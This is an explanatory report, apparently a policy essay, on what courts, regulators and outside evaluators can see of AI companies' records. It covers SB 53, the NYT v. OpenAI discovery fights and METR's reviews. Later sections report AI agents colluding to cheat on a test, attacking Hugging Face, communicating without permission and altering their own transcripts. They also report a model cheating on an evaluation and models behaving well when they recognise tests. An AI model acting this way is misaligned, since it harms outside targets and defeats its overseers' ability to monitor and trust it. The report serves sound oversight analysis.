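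SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation and could use general investigative powers to seek records. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.005% of that revenue, compared with a maximum of 3% under the AI Act.

The Hugging Face breach did not have to be reported under SB 53. Goyal and colleagues explain that the law requires reports only of "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly. There are four kinds:

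- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

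A break-in at a company's servers that injures nobody and does limited damage doesn't meet any of the first three definitions. The fourth comes closest, but it excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit deception. Goyal and colleagues summarise this a little too broadly as an exclusion for behaviour in evaluations. The exclusion might not apply if a model deceived its developer during a test meant to measure hacking ability. The state would still have to show that the model deceived OpenAI and that the episode revealed a materially higher catastrophic risk. If the definition applies, the company has 15 days to report the incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

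New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version that the legislature passed that June would have made companies keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, which would have been very useful for checking the 98% figure. Hochul and the legislature then agreed to replace most of the text with provisions modelled on California's. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

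Neither state law gives researchers, evaluators or members of the public the right to inspect a model or its logs. Proposals in Congress, such as the FRONTIER Act, would go further. For now, outsiders in the United States who want to see a company's records without its consent usually have to go to court.

| Law | Who can demand or receive records | Which records | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 91 | European Commission | Documentation and other information about general-purpose models | August 2026 |
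| AI Act, Article 92 | European Commission and experts it appoints | The model itself, including weights, source code and employee-level access | August 2026 |
| AI Act, high-risk rules | National authorities | Automatic logs of high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Approved researchers, through a national regulator | Nonpublic data from very large platforms | October 2025 |
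| SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports, with no right for outsiders to inspect | Critical safety incidents and summaries of risks from internal use | January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | New York State receives reports, with no right for outsiders to inspect | Safety incidents | January 2027 |

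## What have courts made companies hand over?

In the United States, anyone who sues a company can ask for its internal records, and a judge can penalise the company for withholding them. In the biggest such dispute over AI, OpenAI has had to show its opponents its training data and 20 million ChatGPT conversations.

The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had copied millions of its articles to train AI models and that ChatGPT sometimes reproduced the text. Other publishers and groups of book authors also sued, and a federal court in Manhattan now handles many of these cases together. OpenAI's defence is fair use, a rule in US copyright law that allows some copying without permission. Two of the main questions are how much OpenAI copied and how often ChatGPT repeats it to users, and OpenAI holds most of the relevant records.

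### How discovery works

Discovery usually starts with a written request. In February 2024 the Times asked for documents about the use of its articles in training, and for a complete list of the training data. The publishers, who file jointly as the News Plaintiffs (2026), describe this request in a later motion against OpenAI.

The company normally has 30 days to agree or object. OpenAI agreed to let the publishers inspect training data, but told the court in September 2024 that it had no tools to search the data efficiently.

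If the two sides can't settle an objection, a judge decides. Each side is entitled to material that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case, unless it is legally privileged, as a lawyer's advice usually is. To judge proportionality, the court weighs the material's likely value against the burden of producing it, and considers how much is at stake and which side has the information. Courts can also refuse an AI company's request under this test. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Denied Request to Obtain New York Times’ AI Tool Logs* (2025) reports that OpenAI and Microsoft asked for the logs of an AI tool that the Times uses, and that the judge denied the request because she or he found the logs neither relevant nor proportional.

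Secrecy alone rarely justifies refusing to hand over a record. The judge can issue a protective order, which limits who may see the record and what they may do with it. In its *Stipulation and Order Re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2024), the US District Court for the Southern District of New York approved rules the parties had agreed on for inspecting OpenAI's training data. Inspectors had to go to OpenAI's offices in San Francisco or another secure site. OpenAI received their names in advance, and they had to show photo identification and sign in and out. They worked on a locked-down laptop in a secure room, without their own phones or computers, and OpenAI's staff could watch from outside. They could write down statistics, such as the number of matches for a search, but could not copy training data into their notes. If they needed an extract for a court filing, they had to ask OpenAI,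 which had seven business days to supply it or object.

The publishers complained of nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week of the inspection. They later told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased their programs and search results from one machine. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* says instead that a change the publishers had requested to the machine wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive, where they had wrongly stored their searches. According to OpenAI, they only had to run the searches again.

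### The order to keep deleted chats

OpenAI's chat logs were a harder problem because the company was deleting some of them. A company facing a lawsuit normally has to suspend routine deletion of relevant records. In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles evidence disputes in these cases, refused to make OpenAI keep everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted to delete. By May, OpenAI still had not told her it would do this without an order. Wang's *Order* (2025), dated May 13, required the company to keep all the output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it.

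OpenAI appealed to Judge Sidney Stein, who presides over the cases, and he upheld the order in June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he thought it permissible to infer that some users would delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. If they did, the remaining logs would make infringement look rarer than it was. The order also affected people who had nothing to do with the case, such as someone who deleted a chat about an illness that summer and might reasonably have believed it was gone.

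The two sides later agreed that OpenAI no longer had to save newly deleted chats as of September 26, 2025. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) required OpenAI to keep what it had already saved, except for chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. OpenAI also had to keep saving chats from accounts associated with web domains the publishers had named, most of them news sites.

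### Twenty million conversations

The publishers first asked for a sample of 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI proposed 20 million, and the publishers accepted this as a first step. OpenAI then refused to hand over the whole sample and offered instead to search it for conversations involving the publishers' work.

OpenAI (2025) argued in its appeal that the publishers had admitted that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with their claims. In an earlier letter, quoted by Willison (2025), the company said that courts don't let people who sue Google search the private emails of tens of millions of Gmail users.

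If OpenAI's percentage is right, fewer than 2,000 of the 20 million conversations were directly relevant. The publishers still had good reasons to want the rest. If OpenAI picked out the relevant conversations, the publishers would have to trust its method, and a search for exact sentences could miss a close paraphrase. Wang also held that conversations containing none of the publishers' work could be relevant to fair use, since they show what else people use ChatGPT for.

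In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the full sample with identifying details removed. Stein upheld this order too, on January 5, 2026. The ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes his finding that Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the logs. He relied on the reduced size of the sample, the removal of identifying details and the existing protective order. OpenAI had cited a case about wiretaps, but Stein considered the privacy interest weaker here because users had voluntarily given OpenAI their conversations. This reasoning would apply to almost any commercial chatbot. OpenAI says Wang and the Times also relied on Anthropic's willingness to produce five million conversations in another case.

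OpenAI had delivered the sample in December, while its appeal was pending, but had used an AI tool to make over 19 billion redactions, roughly 1,000 per conversation. Wang called the result "unusable". On January 22, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence, OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions. Removing private details without destroying evidence is difficult here because a tool that deletes names may also delete a newspaper's name. The publishers say the second version still hides some of their names and web domains.

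### Missing chats and a disputed search tool

The publishers also say that the sample is no longer representative. They allege that OpenAI deleted about 5% of the selected conversations and replaced them with others before handing over the sample. OpenAI replaced another 731,402, or nearly 4%, because of what it called a processing error.

Replacing 5% of a sample can change what it shows, depending on which conversations were deleted. Suppose one in 10,000 ordinary conversations contains copied news text, and the rate is ten times higher among the million deleted ones. The original sample of 20 million would have contained 2,900 such conversations, with 1,900 among the 19 million that survived and 1,000 among the deleted million. If ordinary conversations replaced the deleted ones, the new sample would contain only about 2,000. If OpenAI can't recover the deleted conversations, nobody can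 check whether they were unusual in this way.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more collections, of 78 million and 10 million conversations. They dated from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). She also ordered the company to hand over parts of its president Greg Brockman's journal. The journal had come to light in Elon Musk's separate lawsuit, according to *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026), on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World. Evidence from one case can help people in another, if they learn that it exists.

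In the same order, Wang found that the employee OpenAI chose to testify on its behalf was not properly prepared. He testified again in April, and in July the publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI, largely because of his answers. They allege that for two years the company told them and the court that it couldn't search its logs for their articles, although it had already built tools to do so. They also say it had assembled the collection of 78 million conversations, with personal details removed, by June 2023. OpenAI spent months opposing requests to hand over the collection, then told the publishers in May 2026 that since April 2025 the collection had been on the machine they used for inspections.

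OpenAI rejects these accusations. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026) reports that the company called the motion an "end run around proving their case" and said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on discovery. OpenAI had earlier told the court that its internal analysis addressed a different, though closely related, question. This may be fair, since a tool that can analyse a prepared collection can't necessarily search billions of compressed chats.

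The publishers want the court to stop OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations and to tell the jury that the logs showed, or would have shown, substantial copying. Under the federal rules, a court can presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if the company intended to deprive its opponents of them. If OpenAI was merely careless, the court can take milder steps to make up for the harm.

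In September OpenAI asked Stein to decide the publishers' claims without a trial. He had not ruled as of November 2, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

### The crash data Tesla said it couldn't find

In 2019 a Tesla Model S hit a parked vehicle in Key Largo, Florida, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The driver was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance software. Angulo and the family of Benavides Leon sued Tesla. The company said it could not find important data about the crash.

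Electrek (2025), a news site that strongly criticised Tesla over the case, reports from the trial transcripts that the car had sent the data to Tesla within about three minutes. This "collision snapshot" included video and readings from the car's systems. The car deleted its own copy once Tesla's server confirmed receiving the snapshot.

Deleting a file often leaves its contents on the storage device until something overwrites them. The plaintiffs took a forensic copy of the Autopilot computer's contents to a hacker known as greentheonly, who specialises in damaged Teslas. Within minutes the hacker found key data marked for deletion and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot, according to a Washington Post account quoted in FlowingData's *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in $243m ruling*. Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million* reports that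 Tesla said it had made a mistake and hadn't thought the data was there.

On August 1, 2025, a jury found Tesla partly liable and awarded $243 million against it. Tesla asked the judge to throw out the verdict, arguing that the plaintiffs' lawyers had misled the jury by bringing up Elon Musk (Condon, 2025, *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict*). The judge refused in February 2026. The jury also heard evidence about Autopilot's design and marketing, so it isn't clear how much the recovered data affected the result.

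The plaintiffs would have had a much harder time disproving Tesla's denial without the car's computer. The publishers have no such device to examine, because ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's computers.

### Secret software in criminal cases

Criminal defendants sometimes want to examine software that prosecutors or judges use against them. The company that owns the software is usually not a party to the case, and courts have disagreed about how much the defendant needs to see.

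Eric Loomis, the defendant in *State v. Loomis*, pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting. The sentencing judge referred to a score from COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely someone is to commit another crime, and gave him six years in prison. The program's owner, Northpointe, treated its method of weighting factors as a trade secret. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the score's accuracy without knowing how the program calculated it.

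Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled against Loomis in July 2016. It reasoned that he could check the answers and public records that went into the score, and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence. It let courts keep using COMPAS as long as the score did not decide the sentence and judges received written warnings about its limits, including the secrecy of its method. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

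By checking the inputs, Loomis could have found a wrong birth date or a conviction that wasn't his, but not a badly chosen weight. He had even less than black-box access, because he had only one set of inputs and one set of scores and couldn't change an answer to see how the score changed.

In *State v. Pickett*, prosecutors in New Jersey wanted to use TrueAllele, a program that analyses mixtures of several people's DNA, to link Corey Pickett to a fatal shooting in Jersey City. His lawyers asked for its source code, about 170,000 lines. The developer, Cybergenetics, offered an inspection under strict conditions, including liability of $1 million if the code leaked. The trial judge refused to order anything more, but in February 2021 an appeals court reversed that decision and ordered access to the code and related documents under a protective order, so that the defence could challenge the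 program's reliability before a jury heard the results. The court noted that independent reviewers had found problems in the code of other DNA programs.

The cases differ partly because of timing. Loomis had already pleaded guilty, and the score was one of several things the judge considered. Pickett had not yet been tried, and the prosecutors had to show that their scientific evidence was reliable. That requirement also gave the court a simple way to put pressure on Cybergenetics, which was not a party to the case, because the court could exclude the DNA results if the company withheld the code. The decisions come from different states, and neither binds courts elsewhere.

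### Chats after a death

Families who sue over a death linked to a chatbot often need the conversations even to describe what went wrong. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents found his ChatGPT conversations on his phone and could quote them when they sued OpenAI that August. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him and that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. Only OpenAI's records could show whether any person or program acted on those flags.

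OpenAI denied responsibility. In November 2025 it said that ChatGPT had told Raine to seek help more than 100 times. It filed the full transcripts under seal, so the public could see only the parts each side chose to quote. Both sides' descriptions of the chats could be accurate. Discovery is also intrusive for families. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had asked the Raines for a list of people who attended their son's memorial, along with any videos and eulogies.

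Other families have had fewer records to rely on. Suzanne Adams's son killed her and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025. Her estate sued OpenAI that December, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions and that the company had declined to provide the full chat history. The estate had to rely on extracts he had posted online. Megan Garcia, who sued the chatbot company Character.AI after her 14-year-old son's death, told a Senate hearing in September 2025 that she had not been allowed to see his last messages because the company claimed they were trade secrets. That claim is much weaker than Northpointe's over its formula, because her son had written half of the conversation. Character.AI and its partner Google agreed to settle her case and several others in January 2026, so no jury will hear the evidence.

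### Who benefits from the evidence

Courts can compel companies to disclose more than they have under any voluntary agreement so far, including private journals and testimony under oath. But a person generally has to be harmed before suing, and a judge will only order evidence relevant to that harm. A researcher who only doubted the invented company's 98% figure would have no case. The publishers can get chat logs because they are suing over copying, but they would have no grounds to ask how OpenAI tests whether its models can help with biological weapons.

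Lawsuits are also slow and expensive. By July 2026, the publishers counted at least 14 motions and 11 hearings related to their request for penalties alone. A large newspaper can pay for this, but most people would need lawyers willing to work for a share of any damages. Companies can also end a case by settling, as Anthropic did when it agreed to pay book authors $1.5 billion.

The public sees only some of what the parties find. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the deposition at the centre of the publishers' motion was largely redacted in the public court documents. Some evidence comes out later. *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes documents released in September 2026, nearly three years after the Times sued. In one, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that publishers faced an "existential threat" from AI products that were "largely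 substitutive".

Confidentiality rules also restrict how the inspectors can share what they find. An expert who found dangerous material in OpenAI's training data could not send it straight to a regulator or a safety researcher, because the inspection rules allowed disclosure only to people authorised under the protective orders. The expert's side would first have to persuade OpenAI or the judge to lift the restriction.

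## What were outside reviewers shown up to August 2026?

Outsiders without a lawsuit or legal powers can see a company's internal records only if the company agrees. The nonprofit evaluator METR has worked under many such agreements, and it usually publishes what it received and on what terms. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 14 evaluations of AI models from March 2023 to August 2026. METR did 11 of them in partnership with the developers. The other three covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. The weights of those models are public, so METR did not need permission.

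In 2024, after some confusion about its role, METR explained that it had never meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

### Testing models and checking methods

At first, outsiders mostly tested models shortly before release, sometimes with little time. In April 2025, TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time* reported METR's complaint about how briefly it could evaluate OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models. METR had used only simple software to run the models as agents, and it expected that more effort would have produced higher scores. A rushed test can therefore make a model look less capable, and so less dangerous, than it is.

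OpenAI showed outsiders more when it prepared GPT-5 that summer. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), outside testers received early versions of the model and some of the company's own results. Those who tested the model's knowledge of biology and hacking also got a version with fewer safeguards, and several organisations could read the raw chain of thought. In return, testers signed non-disclosure agreements and let OpenAI review and approve what they published. The contract extracts that OpenAI released show that the terms of the agreement are also confidential. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, whatever they find, but METR does not accept payment.

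Some outsiders reviewed OpenAI's methods instead of testing a model themselves. Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b, its staff trained the model to be dangerous to find out how much harm someone else could do with it. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI spent several weeks showing reviewers its data and training methods. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, following OpenAI's guidelines on which kinds were in scope. OpenAI changed the experiment in response to some of the reviewers' comments and published its reasons for rejecting others.

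### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In 2025 Anthropic asked METR to criticise the argument in a report by Anthropic's staff, who had concluded that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), a small METR team received a draft on August 20 that included the passages Anthropic planned to remove. The team published its review ten weeks later.

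During that time Anthropic also shared an internal critique of the report, samples of data from its tests of the models' behaviour, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 was not dangerously autonomous. METR could ask Anthropic's staff questions in a shared chat channel and talk to Apollo Research, another evaluator, which had tested an early version of Opus 4.

METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, as it had done with OpenAI for GPT-5. One was that nobody had penalised the model in training for writing down bad intentions. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Anthropic apparently believed its first answer, so a reviewer who only collected answers would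 have repeated the mistake.

METR tried to check the other answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic allowed private interviews, but METR had done only one by the time it published. That employee's account broadly matched the checklist. METR had no direct way to verify Anthropic's estimate of how much it had scaled up training between models.

Under a mutual non-disclosure agreement, Anthropic could review METR's text before publication, but it made no changes. METR agreed that the risk was low. Its objections had some effect on the report, since the published review listed three significant problems, down from six in an earlier draft.

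METR did two more reviews of this kind in early 2026. For the first, on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, it again received the unredacted report. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), this version contained five passages missing from the public one. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found several of the supporting claims weak. It was particularly concerned that the model might have behaved well in some tests because it recognised them as tests.

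The second review, published in May, was more critical. It examined Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic showed METR an internal review, some results from monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up the company's research, and the questions from a survey of how staff used the model. METR (2026) concluded that the survey was too small and too crudely worded to provide much evidence about the risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", a small real example of the problem with the invented company's 31 discarded answers.

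METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any important field. In the sabotage review, METR also wrote that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been public for weeks without a major incident. Reviewers would not have this kind of evidence about a model that a company uses only internally.

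### Four companies at once

METR's next project, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between February 16 and March 16. METR could read the raw chains of thought of the companies' most capable internal models, and the companies told it what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how quickly AI was progressing.

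The main question was whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it very hard to stop. It expected this to change within months and ran a second assessment from August to October.

The terms gave METR more freedom than before. It wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which of their nonpublic facts it could use in the public report. They had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments.

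However, a company could withdraw without announcing it publicly at any point before it approved the use of its information. If a fifth company had taken part and then left because its private report was alarming, the published report could have looked the same. Outsiders could not treat a withdrawal as bad news because they would not know about it. Some of the companies may have agreed to take part because they could leave quietly.

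METR disclosed other compromises. It needs good relations with the companies, so it left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on its conclusions. One reader commented below the report that the "evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the four companies, so a customer or regulator could not easily use the report to tell which had the worst safeguards.

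### GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR returned to testing a single model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR API access to the finished model, to a "railfree" version without the usual safeguards, and to the raw chain of thought. It also supplied a guide to running the model with OpenAI's agent software, and it updated its answers to the questionnaire from the four-company study.

METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval for its post, but the two had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information. METR said it had not changed its conclusions or tone as a result, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

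The evaluation relied heavily on information from OpenAI. The model's cheating had spoiled METR's own measurement, but METR still concluded that the model was not far ahead of others, based partly on test scores OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend in AI progress.

OpenAI's reports of its own incidents had also reassured METR about the company's monitoring. Less than a month later, OpenAI took about a week to notice that its agents were attacking another company. It later disclosed that agents had been communicating without permission during training since May, which was before METR finished its evaluation. A company can tell evaluators only about the incidents it has noticed, so METR's evidence was weaker than it seemed.

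### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a cybersecurity test began cooperating to cheat, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face. On July 20, OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible, and it said so publicly the next day, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

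A week later, METR said that outside investigators of such an incident should establish what the agents did and why, then trace the behaviour to its causes in training and judge whether the company's remedies would work. According to The Decoder, METR thought a full investigation could take weeks or months. On July 29, METR and OpenAI agreed to a much smaller one.

METR sent two of its staff, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, along with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices and ended up spending six, over three visits. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. The agreement listed seven questions:

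- Which models took part, and were they meant for the public, for internal use or only for testing?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What were their main actions, and in what order?
- What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
- Did they actively conceal what they were doing?
- Did they work together, and how?
- Did the test itself contribute to their behaviour?

The first six resembled questions that METR had proposed in its own plan, and OpenAI asked for the seventh.

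Everything else was out of scope. METR says it could not pursue several questions from its plan: whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, how training had produced the behaviour, and how to correct it. The investigators also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, OpenAI's own inquiry or its planned remedies. They did not examine whether the agents had used the same channel to attack anyone besides Hugging Face.

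OpenAI also limited the period to June 26 to July 13. This left out the unauthorised communication in May and a breach of OpenAI's own systems that continued after July 13. Nearly all the transcripts dated from July 7 or later, which may be why some accounts, including a summary that METR and Redwood Research posted, give the period as July 7 to 13.

### How the evidence grew

At the start of their first visit, the investigators had about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and part of the record of the agents' messages to each other. They asked for more each time they found a gap.

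| Visit | Agent transcripts | Message records | Estimated coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80, then about 285 | About 150,000 entries, then 1.2 million late on the last day | Unknown |
| August 5–6 | About 285 | 1.2 million entries | Roughly 30% of activity related to the attack |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300 | 1.2 million entries | Just over 90% of activity on the main message channel |

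After the first visit, the investigators sent OpenAI a detailed request for broader data but offered to publish without it if the report could explain what was missing. OpenAI accepted the offer because collecting everything would take a long time. On the second visit, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen were about the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to a transcript. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages related to the attack, traced about a quarter, and estimated that the true figure was roughly 30%. It then invited the investigators back and gave them a much larger set it had assembled with a simple keyword search.

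The investigators tested that set in the same way and found the likely author of 99 out of 100 messages, although for six of these they could not find the exact action that sent or generated the message. One failure in 100 is good evidence that few agents were missing, but up to about 5% of the messages could still have come from agents outside the set.

Most of the transcripts also had small gaps, partly because resets of the agents' working environments had erased recent activity. In *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*, Kahn (2026) raises the question of why OpenAI had not preserved about 10% of the logs. That figure is about right, but it is an estimate of what was missing from the investigators' data. OpenAI may still have some of the missing material, and the investigators could not search the company's systems to check.

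### The model they could not question

About 95% of the agents were copies of an unreleased model that OpenAI calls its "highly-persistent internal model". The investigators could read those agents' reasoning but could not run the model, so they could not put it back in the same situation with one detail changed, as Anthropic did when investigating its own incidents. Such a test could have shown, for example, whether the agents would still have joined the attack if their original task had been possible.

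OpenAI said its own researchers could not use the model either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. That was OpenAI's decision, though it may have been a sensible precaution. The weights apparently still exist, so the company could allow a controlled test later. The investigators had access to GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for the other 5% or so of the agents, and nine OpenAI researchers answered their questions in some depth.

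### Using AI to read the transcripts

Many of the transcripts were several million tokens long. If the average were only two million, or about 1.5 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 130,000 hours to read all 1,300. The investigators therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. It searched the transcripts for particular kinds of behaviour, wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis and picked out short passages for them to check.

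The model made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. It left a large amount of data out of a draft chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Kahn quotes Greenblatt describing the AI analysis as "often missing key details, wrong," overconfident or very hard to understand. The investigators could check individual passages, but it was much harder to tell whether the model had overlooked something important. They also ran out of time to read much of its output. They ran 12 searches over the full set of transcripts but had little or no time to use the results of at least three.

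GPT-5.6 Sol was also a poor choice for describing the agents' actions, because copies of it had taken part in the attack. The investigators found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's action was plainly malicious and deceptive. They did not catch it lying, but they were not confident they would have noticed if it had lied.

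These problems affect some findings more than others. Much of the evidence that the agents cooperated is in the messages themselves, which the investigators could sample and trace. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people is less secure, because it depends on the model having searched more than a thousand transcripts properly and judged the agents fairly. Albergotti (2026) argued in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI* that the investigation was a real test of the idea that people can use AI to defend themselves against rogue AI, and that the idea fell short. That may be too harsh, because without AI the investigators could not have covered this much material in the time they had.

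### Altered records

Agents had altered at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, so that parts of them did not show what had happened. The changes the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, but an early AI search for deception had missed them, and the investigators discovered them only on their third visit. A later search aimed at such changes also missed some, so 96 is a minimum.

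The investigators found no sign of larger or better-hidden changes, though they could not rule them out. They also could not rule out that agents had tampered with the message records, which OpenAI copied on July 20, after agents had broken further into its systems. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts. The investigators noticed nothing to suggest otherwise, but they had no independent record to check this against, a problem Kasparov would also have had with IBM's logs.

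### Was the investigation independent?

Critics objected mainly to OpenAI's control over the inquiry. OpenAI chose the dates, had to agree to the questions, supplied the data and the AI tools, and could remove nonpublic information from the report. Kahn cites Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, who said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation in this way. Kahn wants a regulator that can compel companies to hand over evidence. Other critics pointed out that OpenAI could decline to invite the same people next time.

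The investigators confirmed some of this. They wrote that they knew while drafting that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this had affected some of their decisions. They stood by their conclusions, but they also edited the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, whereas METR had said that it did not change the tone of its post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

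The investigators said OpenAI had been forthcoming and had shared more than a thousand transcripts, including the raw chain of thought, while its own inquiry was still going on. They called the exercise an "excellent precedent" for investigating similar incidents. Platformer noted that OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose so much.

The outside report also contained information missing from OpenAI's own 37-page account, which was published the same day, August 26. Forlini points out that OpenAI's account left out the prompt the company had given the agents. The 91-page outside report did not print the full prompt either, but it summarised the instructions and quoted the agents' reasoning. It also corrected press accounts of why the agents had attacked Hugging Face. However, the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. For events before and after the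 agreed dates, readers have to rely mostly on OpenAI's word.

The critics are right that this investigation was not independent in the way that plane crash investigations are, but the investigators did more than endorse OpenAI's account. They showed that the first sets of transcripts were badly incomplete and persuaded the company to provide more, though they could not have forced it to. If OpenAI had not invited them back after the second visit, they would have had to rely on transcripts covering less than a third of the attack, without knowing that agents had altered some of those transcripts.

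## What can evaluators working inside the companies see?

In September 2026, amid public alarm over the attack on Hugging Face, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the promise first, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the pledge. Amodei wanted every leading AI company to give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of embedded evaluators, who work inside the company but are employed elsewhere. They would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both its finished models and how it trained them. Anthropic would do this whether or not its rivals did. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge on September 12, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*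 (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Evaluators with employee-like access can use roughly the same internal tools and information as company staff in a similar role. Both companies also have much looser commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the accord as a pledge to "partner with independent external auditors or evaluators". A company could probably satisfy that wording by letting one firm test one model through an API.

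Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model can do serious harm while only the company's staff are using it, and the danger depends partly on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. This should be less of a problem for an evaluator inside the company, who can read records of the model's everyday work. Apollo had an interest in the argument because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator itself.

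On September 18 the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of evaluation groups, set out conditions in an open letter. Dozens of people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). The signatories wanted evaluators to have the same access to systems, data, tools and workspaces as the company's internal assessors. They also wanted evaluators to be able to go to the board, publish their results and work without fear of retaliation, and they wanted each company to take in several evaluators with different specialities. METR, a member of the coalition, would soon be working under whatever terms the companies offered.

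### METR at Anthropic

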